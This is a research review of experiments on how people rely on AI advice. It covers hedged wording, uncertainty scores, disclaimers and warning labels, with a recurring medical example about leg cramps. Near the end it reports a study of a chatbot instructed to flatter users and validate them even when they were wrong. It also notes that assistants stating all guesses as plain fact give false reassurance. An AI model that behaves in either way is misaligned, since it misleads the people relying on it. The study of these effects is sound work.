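Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could consult or ignore an AI assistant. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. Their three main experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

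Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation and no sign of doubt. Participants opened the chat for about half of the puzzles, and the table shows how often they followed the model's answer when they did.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Selective reliance |
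|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 6 points |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% | −5 points |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 92% | 58% | 35 points |

The time limit made no reliable difference to how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants did much better when they earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected more than twice as many wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Because the rewards and feedback always came together, their separate effects are unknown. Rewards alone may not be enough, since Marcoccia and colleagues found the drop in "I don't know" replies even though participants had an incentive to be accurate.

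People followed 80 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, but it didn't necessarily cause all those errors. Many people would have reached the same answers without it, and nobody recorded their own answer first. A better comparison is with the group that had no assistant, which solved 46 percent of the puzzles in the first experiment. People with the assistant solved 71 percent of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 32 percent of those for which it had the wrong one, including puzzles for which they never opened the chat.

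If the assistant affected only people who opened the chat, a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3/0.528) and a right answer raised it by about 46 (25.2/0.544). This assumption is plausible, because in the second experiment people who used the chat at most once were about as accurate as people without it. On these figures, having the assistant improves accuracy overall if it is right more than 36 percent of the time (14.3/(14.3 + 25.2) = 0.36). Readily accepting its answers can therefore improve results in puzzles where all mistakes are equally bad, but it would be a poor policy for deciding whether calf pain can wait, because wrongly waiting can do much more harm than seeing a doctor unnecessarily.

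The word "surrender" also suggests that people accepted the AI's answer without checking it, which the experiments did not observe directly. They counted a person who examined the explanation and missed the flaw the same as one who copied the answer at once. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that nearly all the studies it reviewed measured whether people relied on an AI's answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. The distinction affects the remedy, because a reminder to check won't help someone who has already checked and can't find the mistake.

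### Confidence before and after advice

Wrong advice can also make people more confident. In the first puzzle experiment, people with the assistant were 77 percent confident on average, compared with 65 percent for people without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* had people rate their confidence in themselves and in the AI separately, from 1 to 7, before and after they planned each of four events. In its first study, 200 people could choose to see suggestions ChatGPT had written, and did so for 81 percent of the events. Those who asked for suggestions became more confident in the AI, while those who declined gained more confidence in themselves than those who asked. But confident planners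 were also less likely to ask, so the advice itself might not have caused the difference.

The second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not for two of the events. Receiving advice again raised confidence in the AI. This time, however, the researchers report that self-confidence rose more among those who received advice, and conclude that the advice caused the larger rise.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. For people with average confidence beforehand, advice made no difference to self-confidence afterwards (p = 0.999). Later ratings followed earlier ones less closely with advice (a slope of 0.68) than without it (0.79), but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.042). Since the two lines meet at the average, these slopes imply that advice slightly raised the self-confidence of people who started below average and slightly lowered that of people who started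 above it. The shift is about a tenth of a standard deviation for someone who started one standard deviation from the average, and it didn't carry over to the last event, which everyone planned without help.

The advice had a clearer effect on what people wrote. Plans written with it covered 56 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44 percent for plans written without it. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the AI's suggestions, and people who saw the suggestions included 18 percent of those steps, compared with 25 percent for people who worked alone. An assistant that lists remedies for cramps but omits the warning signs of a blood clot could do harm in this way even if everything it wrote were true.

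### How lay people judge AI medical answers

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, comes closer to the question about cramps. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people who were not medical experts to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had rated the model's answers as high or low in accuracy.

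*Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) summarises a study in which participants could not tell which answers came from doctors, but preferred the AI's. They rated the AI's accurate answers highest, and its inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors'. According to the study's own paper, they were also about as inclined to follow the inaccurate AI answers as the doctors'.

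Participants rated inaccurate AI answers somewhat lower than accurate ones, but not lower than doctors' answers. Because participants couldn't identify the source, the writing itself is a more likely cause of the high ratings than faith in AI. This may also explain why people can say they prefer a human doctor and still be impressed by an AI's medical advice. However, the study used answers that doctors wrote on a website, and people might trust a doctor more in person. It also measured participants' intentions rather than their actions.

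### Who gives AI advice more weight

Most lay people initially seem to give AI advice at least as much weight as human advice. They give it more weight than a stranger's advice when the AI can argue for it, but there is no good evidence that they give it more weight than a known expert's. The weight then depends on what the user knows, whether they chose to ask, and whether they find out about mistakes.

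Experts tend to give AI advice less weight than lay people do, which can be a mistake. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Knowledge protects people better against wrong advice when it is specific to the question. Jones and colleagues estimated across their four experiments that an AI arguing against a correct answer would succeed 82 percent of the time if the person was 50 percent confident, but 60 percent of the time if they were 90 percent confident. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the same increase in confidence lowered the AI's success only from 83 to 77 percent. The AI's success therefore depended less on confidence alone than on whether the person had good reason to be confident.

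People lose this defence when questions are difficult. When participants had low confidence in their first answer, averaging about 22 percent, AI advisors persuaded them 84 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in the experiment with the most confident students. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of confidence, because the AI was always wrong in the experiment with the confident students but wrong only about half the time with the less confident participants. Still, the direction of the effect matches the findings on human advice, and someone who has no idea why their legs cramp is more like the less confident participants.

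People who saw the correct answers adjusted their reliance on the AI more than on a person. After four conversations, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 90 percent of the time, and one that had been right half the time persuaded them 55 percent of the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. This pattern resembles the older finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. The smaller gap for human advisors may also mean that they were too unconvincing to benefit from a good record.

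People who weren't shown the correct answers barely adjusted to an AI's past mistakes. In one experiment, an AI that had been wrong in four straight conversations persuaded students 89 percent of the time in the fifth, compared with 90 percent for one that had always been right. The students rated the first AI as wrong more often, 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense of the problem but didn't act on it. In a separate experiment with the same kind of question, showing people the answers reduced the always-wrong AI's success rate to 61 percent, so it still persuaded them most of the time when they were unsure.

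In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who enjoyed thinking opened it less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer. Their advantage seems to have come mainly from working on the puzzle themselves.

People who ask for AI advice may also rely on it more than people who receive it without asking. In the event-planning studies, 53 percent of plans were very similar to the AI's text when participants had requested it, but only 25 percent were when the researchers had assigned it. The two studies differed in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, experiments that show advice to everyone may underestimate how readily someone who asked for it, like the person with cramps, will follow it.

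## Experiments with AI answers that express uncertainty

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the assistant never expressed doubt, and people followed most of its wrong answers. The person with cramps, by contrast, read that magnesium "might" help. Since 2023, several experiments have added hedges like this to AI answers, or shown the model's uncertainty in other ways, and measured how many people still followed the answers.

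### Random hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source, including the internet. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant, with links to sources. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

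One of these groups saw only plain answers. For the other two, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" of half the answers with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers added the hedges at random, so whether an answer was hedged was unrelated to whether it was right.

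| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% | 89% | 67% |
| First-person hedges on half | 75% | 73% | 90% | 52% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 78% | 68% | 89% | 60% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 35% |

People without AI never saw its answers, so their "agreement" is how often they reached the same answers on their own. The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance.

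First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so this is only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

People wanted to use the system less when it hedged in the first person. Their average rating was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for impersonal hedges and 3.25 for plain answers. This may be because first-person hedges led more people to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations. In their comments, about 21 percent of those who saw first-person hedges did so, compared with 7 percent of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Participants in the sports studies similarly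 thought less of advisors who were unsure than of advice that was uncertain.

Much of the AI's harmful influence remained when it hedged. People without AI gave the same wrong answers as the AI 35 percent of the time. Seeing the AI's answers without hedges raised this by about 32 percentage points, and seeing them with first-person hedges on half of the answers raised it by 17.

The group without AI was the most accurate, but the AI was wrong half the time, which is a severe test. Plain answers lowered accuracy by 31.7 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 10.6 points when it was right. By these figures, plain answers improve accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75 percent of the time (31.7/(31.7 + 10.6)). With first-person hedges on half the answers, the threshold falls to about 58 percent (16.9/(16.9 + 12.3)). Both thresholds assume that people would react the same way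 to a more accurate AI.

### How a random hedge could improve accuracy

With first-person hedges, accuracy rose by 9 points and selective reliance rose from 22 to 38 points, even though the hedges were random and gave no clue about which answers were wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy would not have changed if the hedges had only made people reject equal shares of right and wrong answers. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.2, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more cautious.

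Participants most likely got the extra information by checking the answers, since it must have come from somewhere other than the hedge. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of plain ones. Thirteen participants across the two hedged groups wrote that the AI's uncertainty prompted them to search, and 11 wrote that it prompted them to use the links.

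The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Taken together, the groups given hedged answers did not search, click links or spend time on the questions significantly more than the group given plain answers. Participants may also have overstated how much they checked. They said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third.

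Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and plain answers within each group. First-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers from 56 to 48 percent and with right answers from 92 to 89 percent. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers from 67 to 52 percent, but also with right answers from 95 to 83 percent, which looks more like general caution. Neither group was significantly more accurate on hedged answers than on plain ones.

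The first-person group's advantage can't have come only from the hedged answers. Its members also agreed with 56 percent of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67 percent among people who never saw a hedge. Perhaps reading "I'm not sure" several times made them more careful with everything the AI wrote. An experiment that compared only hedged and plain answers within one group would miss this effect.

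The participants were not asking about their own symptoms, and they had to choose yes or no. Someone worried about a real illness might check more carefully or be more eager to accept a reassuring answer.

### When the wording is all that readers have

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that each of an AI's answers was right. The questions came from school and professional exams or from trivia quizzes. Kim and colleagues' participants could look for better information, but these participants had little except the AI's explanation to judge by, so Steyvers and colleagues' results show more directly how readers interpret the explanation.

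In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the explanations that three language models produced by default. The researchers used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers' confidence scored about 0.6. The explanations conveyed little of the information about likely errors that the models' probabilities contained.

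The other 179 people read explanations that the researchers had instructed the models to write as not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers' confidence rose with each increase in expressed certainty, for all three models. This agrees with the studies of probability words.

Readers were also more confident in long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A". But the extra text didn't help them recognise errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences.

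An assistant that follows "magnesium might help" with a paragraph about how magnesium affects muscles may therefore undo part of the hedge's effect. The paragraph could be true and still provide little evidence that magnesium relieves cramps. But Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in answers, so it is unclear how many more people would buy a supplement after reading a longer explanation.

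Each question appeared with all three levels of confidence, regardless of how confident the model was. To see what better-matched wording would do, the researchers reanalysed only the ratings where the wording matched the model's own confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the AI's actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, though. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 percent of those questions.

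This limitation may matter less for suggestions to act. Someone taking a multiple-choice test has to pick an answer even if they have no better idea than the AI's, whereas someone who learns that magnesium is unlikely to help can decide not to buy it without knowing what would work instead. But if a pain might be a blood clot, doing nothing is risky, and doubting the AI's answer helps only if it leads the person to see a doctor.

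### Particular phrases and the assistant's usual tone

People reacted much more strongly to hedges in an early trivia game. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". Players decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90 percent of both confident replies and plain ones, such as "The answer is", but only about 10 percent of uncertain ones.

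Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, agreed with more than 70 percent of hedged answers. The game made rejection easy because looking up the answer took no effort and players never saw the AI's answer, so they had no plausible name to anchor on. The game's 10 percent figure is therefore a good measure of how people interpret an uncertain phrase, but a poor estimate of how many would follow a specific suggestion that comes with one.

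The same researchers also ran games of 50 questions in which players got feedback after each choice, with 25 new players in each version. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, players learned to use them and made the right choice 97 percent of the time. In another version, five of the first 20 replies were confident but wrong. The wording was accurate in the later rounds, but players still made the right choice only 86 percent of the time. Five hesitant but correct replies caused no such lasting drop. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players to screen out people who weren't trying, so ordinary users would probably learn less well.

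*REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found that the effect of a phrase depends on its context. Players in its games relied on moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", about 5 points more often when the AI otherwise sounded unsure than when it otherwise sounded certain. They relied on replies with uncertain phrases 15 percent of the time for mathematics questions, compared with 7 percent for law. Adding a friendly greeting raised reliance by less than 2 percent on average.

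An assistant's usual wording can therefore change how readers interpret its hedges. The same "I think" may sound like a warning from an assistant that usually writes "magnesium will help" and like a recommendation from one that usually writes "possibly".

### Hedges that mark errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether better placement makes hedges more useful by comparing hedges that appeared only on errors with hedges that depended on a model's own uncertainty. The study used recordings of a puzzle that a person and an AI had solved together. The person saw the target pattern and told the AI which piece to place, while the AI saw the 24 available pieces, many of which looked alike. If the person asked for "the pink spiral piece" and there were two, the AI might choose the wrong one.

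The AI was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers showed 210 new participants the conversation up to a particular move and asked them to judge that move from the point of view of the person giving instructions. Participants could accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece in only 36 percent of the moves.

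Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The first used the default messages, which often just repeated the person's vague description. In three others, the researchers added a precise description, with or without hedges, of the piece the AI had placed. The fifth kept the default messages but let participants see the board.

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Selective reliance |
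|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Precise description, hedges only on errors | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Precise description, hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Default message, visible board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

With the default messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points because participants could compare the piece with the instruction. It contained no hedge and didn't make the AI sound less confident. The specific details made errors easier to catch here, although such details can also make a writer seem more expert.

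To place the hedges on errors, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct pieces, hedging about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Compared with the description alone, acceptance of wrong moves fell by another 21 points, although this only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Acceptance of right moves fell by 5 points. Participants given these hedges did about as well as those who could see the board.

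A real assistant can't identify which of its answers are wrong, so the more realistic version added a hedge whenever a separate query about which piece the person meant produced probabilities spread widely across the pieces. These hedges made the AI sound just as unsure as the hedges on errors did, but selective reliance was 27 points lower than with the hedges on errors.

The realistic hedges may have been counterproductive compared with the description alone. Out of 100 moves, 36 of them right, participants would accept about 4 fewer wrong moves (64 × 0.069) but also about 7 fewer right ones (36 × 0.185). The trade would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong move did more than one and a half times as much harm as accepting a right move did good. However, the difference in selective reliance between these two versions was not statistically significant, so the hedges may have been useless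 rather than harmful.

The hedges were poorly placed, which largely explains the result. About 69 percent of them fell on wrong moves, but 64 percent of all moves were wrong, so random hedges would have done almost as well. Hedges also reduced acceptance more for right moves, from 87 to 49 percent, than for wrong moves, from 57 to 41 percent. Only 13 right moves received a hedge, so the size of the first drop is uncertain.

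Poelitz and colleagues found the same problem in two later OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All three models' uncertainty predicted their own errors only weakly, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.66. The models became less certain when an instruction was vague. But when the researchers added pieces that closely resembled the right one, errors rose from 19 to 50 percent while the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose one of the similar pieces, with almost as much confidence as they had shown in the right one. An assistant could make the same kind of error by confusing two remedies with similar names, and its answer would contain no hedge.

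Participants judged recorded moves, so their choices had no effect on the puzzle. They lost nothing by asking for an explanation, so people in a hurry might accept more wrong moves than these participants did. The person with cramps is also in a weaker position than someone directing a puzzle. They know what they want, but they can't tell from an exact description of a supplement whether it will work.

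### Answers that carry no hedge

Hedging some answers could make the unhedged ones more persuasive, including those that are wrong. In the earlier invented example, acceptance of unhedged wrong answers rose by 30 points, and the experiments allow a rough check of that figure.

In the puzzle study, participants who saw hedges based on the model's uncertainty accepted 62 percent of the wrong moves that carried no hedge, compared with 56 percent of the same moves in the version without hedges. When hedges appeared only on errors, participants accepted 37 percent of the errors left unhedged, compared with 51 percent in the version without hedges. In the medical experiment, people who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 67 percent of the wrong answers that carried no hedge, the same as people who saw no hedges. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with 56 percent.

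Only one of these four comparisons suggests extra reassurance, of 6 points, and two suggest the opposite. A rise of 30 points therefore looks unrealistic, at least in a short session. People who use an assistant for months may learn to treat its hedges as the only warning they need, as the players who received feedback began to do.

The greater danger seems to be that plain statements are already persuasive. People in the trivia game relied on them nearly 90 percent of the time without any record of the AI's accuracy, although the hedged replies they also saw may have made the plain ones sound surer by contrast. In the medical experiment, one group saw no hedges, and plain answers still raised agreement with wrong answers from 35 to 67 percent. An assistant that writes all its guesses as plain statements gives users false reassurance about each one.

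### Scores, coloured words and diagrams

An assistant can also show its uncertainty separately from the wording of its answer, for example as a percentage. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three such displays in an experiment with 192 people. The experiment followed Kim and colleagues' design, using eight difficult medical questions and an AI that got half of them wrong. All participants saw the same answers, with links and a search panel beside them.

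One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw the answer as a diagram, with a central claim linked to the arguments for and against it and a percentage for each. The last group saw each word on a red background, which was darker for words the model had assigned a lower probability while writing. The table uses the estimates in the paper's text, which differ slightly from those in its results table.

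| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Selective reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Diagram with scores | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Coloured words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

The coloured words significantly increased agreement with the AI, by similar amounts whether it was right or wrong. This is possibly because most words in an answer are easy for a model to predict, so readers see only a few red patches and conclude that the rest is sound. But the probability of a word is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may give a word low probability only because a synonym would fit equally well, and it may give high probability to the words of a false statement.

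The diagram reduced outside checking but did not change agreement with the AI. With the diagram, people clicked links for 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent without any display, and searched the web for 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. They were also less confident in their own answers and reported relying on the AI more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without leaving the page.

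Less checking did not measurably reduce accuracy. According to the paper's table of results, searching fell mainly when the AI was right, from 27 to 15 percent of questions. When the AI was wrong, people shown the diagram searched on 32 percent of questions, compared with 33 percent for those without a display. The diagram may have helped people skip some unnecessary searches, but it did not help them reach better answers.

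None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or selective reliance. First-person hedges did help in the earlier experiment, and the different results may come from how each experiment assigned uncertainty to answers. Kim and colleagues added strong expressions of doubt to half the answers, including half the wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues kept the model's own estimates, which often understate uncertainty when the answer is wrong, so a low uncertainty score could reassure people about a wrong answer instead of warning them.

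The results therefore don't show that words work better than numbers. The three displays differed in both how the researchers calculated the uncertainty and how they presented it, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of detail either. To compare words with numbers, researchers would have to express the same estimate both ways for the same answers.

Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was not, averaging about 5.9 and 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Their confidence did not depend on whether the AI explained its uncertainty, its verdict or nothing.

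Numerical scores can also make people more selective about which AI advice they accept without improving their decisions. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study had the same problem when they recognised that an answer was doubtful but had no better one.

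### How much uptake remains, and when hedges make people more selective

When people could see the AI's suggestion, they accepted 34 to 52 percent of wrong suggestions that were hedged, 8 to 25 percentage points less than for comparable wrong suggestions without a hedge. These figures cover both medical questions and puzzle moves, and some people would have given the same wrong medical answers without any AI. Even so, a few words of doubt are unlikely to stop most people who would otherwise follow a suggestion.

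Whether a hedge improves selective reliance depends on where it appears. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance by the same number of points, k, on right and wrong answers. Then

change in selective reliance = k × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

If hedges are random, they cover equal shares of the wrong and right answers, and the change is zero. In the puzzle study, hedges covered about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones, and hedges on wrong moves lowered acceptance by about 25 points. The formula therefore predicts a gain of about 12 points. The actual gain over the description alone was 16 points.

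Realistic hedges would probably help much less. Poelitz and colleagues calculated what would happen if the three models hedged every move where their uncertainty was above its median. The hedges would cover 57 to 68 percent of wrong moves, but also 41 to 48 percent of right ones. These shares differ by 9 to 27 points, so a hedge that lowered acceptance by 25 points would improve selective reliance by only about 2 to 7 points. This gain could disappear if people reacted more strongly to hedges on right answers than on wrong ones, as they appeared to in the puzzle study.

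A poorly targeted hedge can still help if it prompts people to check the answer and they have a good way to check. Checking makes acceptance fall more for wrong answers than for right ones, an effect the formula leaves out. This is the most likely explanation for why random hedges helped in the medical experiment, where people could search the web. The person with cramps can also search the web before buying magnesium, so "I'm not sure, but" may help them even if the assistant hedges many good suggestions too.

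The same wording is much less adequate for sudden calf pain. If a third to a half of people still followed the wrong advice after reading "I'm not sure, but it's probably just a cramp", many people with a blood clot would wait. Their safety would depend on whether the hedge led them to see a doctor, which none of these experiments measured.

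## Experiments on disclaimers, sources and prompts to think first

Besides hedging the wording of an answer, companies can put a notice under it, attach an explanation or links, or have the user do something before it appears. The person with cramps may see several of these measures around a single suggestion about magnesium. Ideally, they would lead people to reject wrong suggestions and keep right ones without taking much time or patience. Few experiments have measured all of these effects at once.

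### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three responses to doubtful advice: skepticism (recognising that it may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. Someone may doubt the suggestion about magnesium and buy the supplement anyway, or look it up on a website that repeats the same mistake.

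Doubt alone may have little effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to judge an AI assistant's plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a stated requirement. Afterwards, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether the person had noticed it. People had accepted the faulty part in 24 percent of the cases where they said they had noticed the mistake, 90 percent of those where they said they had only suspected a problem, and 92 percent of those where they said they had noticed nothing.

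Participants' recollections may exaggerate the contrast, since people who accepted a faulty plan may not want to admit that they saw the fault. Even so, vague suspicion seems to have been nearly useless, and a general notice can hardly prompt more specific suspicion.

### Notices that never change

Suppose a user thinks four out of five of an assistant's answers are right, which makes the odds 4 to 1, and then reads a notice under one of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives

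odds after the notice = odds before × (share of right answers with the notice / share of wrong answers with the notice)

ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes appears under every answer, right or wrong, so if the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1, the notice doesn't change them. A hedge that appeared on 10 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones would lower the odds to 0.8 to 1 for a hedged answer (4 × 0.1/0.5) and raise them to 7.2 to 1 for an unhedged one (4 × 0.9/0.5).

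A fixed notice could still help indirectly. It might correct a user's belief that the assistant is nearly always right, although the user would then trust its good suggestions less too. It might also prompt the user to check the advice, as random hedges may have done in the medical experiment.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested that warning on 186 medical students. Each student read descriptions of three patients whose symptoms fitted two diagnoses, and chose a diagnosis for each patient. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct. Students switched diagnoses 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

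The students mostly kept their own diagnosis, so there was little reliance for the notice to reduce. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the notice halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Both diagnoses were plausible by design, so the trial can't show whether the notice affects responses to right and wrong advice differently.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the same notice on misleading text. In the first experiment, some of the 603 participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of tax cuts for companies and high earners. The article made readers more favourable to such policies, and the notice had no detectable effect on this shift. A longer passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false lowered trust in AI-generated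 information, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence either. Readers may not have known which claims to doubt, much as people who learn of an advisor's financial interest don't know how far to discount the advice.

A second experiment, with 620 people, added a short fact-check after a similar article. The fact-check described some of the arguments as misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the policy. It reduced the article's influence by about a third of a standard deviation, and when it was combined with the longer warning, the article had no detectable influence. The fact-check probably works better than the warning alone, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. It also requires someone to know that the text is wrong, and an assistant that could detect the error could correct its answer instead. Neither experiment tested whether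 the warnings made people reject accurate text.

Warnings sometimes don't even change people's attitudes. In a trial reported in *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) had about 5,000 people look for advice on renting and health on government web pages. Some pages had a full-page chatbot, and one version of it mentioned the risks of AI. With or without that mention, 59 percent of users agreed that AI is trustworthy, compared with 46 percent of people who had no chatbot. Using the chatbot apparently affected people's opinion of AI more than reading about its risks did. The trial didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it didn't test whether mentioning the risks made people less likely to follow such advice.

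In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that named a specific fault, sycophancy. They had 2,610 people each discuss a real conflict in their life with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Two versions of the chat had a permanent banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".

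These banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their interest in using it again. But people who saw them were about as convinced that they were in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner. The results don't rule out a small benefit, of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation in how right people felt. The banners also did not change how understood and cared for people felt. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through these feelings.

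Longer training doesn't give full protection either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians who could consult a version of ChatGPT whose suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about six fictitious patients than those with an error-free version. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

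### A disclaimer that may have helped

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for a fixed notice. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated quantities in pictures, such as the number of chickpeas. They answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answer. Half of the advice was good. One group saw only the advice and its explanation, while another also saw a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.

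A third group saw advice with red or pink highlighting on words for which the model's confidence was low. The last group got advice that supported an answer without stating it, so for the estimates, participants had to do the final calculation themselves.

The table covers cases where the advice differed from the first answer. Following the advice means switching to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions and moving any distance toward the AI's number on the estimates.

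| Presentation | LSAT: helpful advice followed | LSAT: unhelpful advice followed | Estimates: helpful advice followed | Estimates: unhelpful advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the LSAT questions, the reminder raised selective reliance from 10 to 27 points, although its wording was the same under every answer. It also took little extra time. The researchers had asked participants not to use other sources, so participants may have followed the reminder by rereading the question and the explanation more carefully. Rereading can expose a bad argument on the LSAT because each question contains everything a reader needs to answer it. A reader can't check a claim like "magnesium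 might help" this way, because the evidence isn't in the text.

The result is fragile because the improvement in the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice followed was only just significant (p = 0.04) and was one of many comparisons. The reminder did not significantly improve final accuracy or change selectivity on the estimates. Participants also found the advice less helpful with the reminder. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice they see all the time, so its effect is probably strongest in a short experiment.

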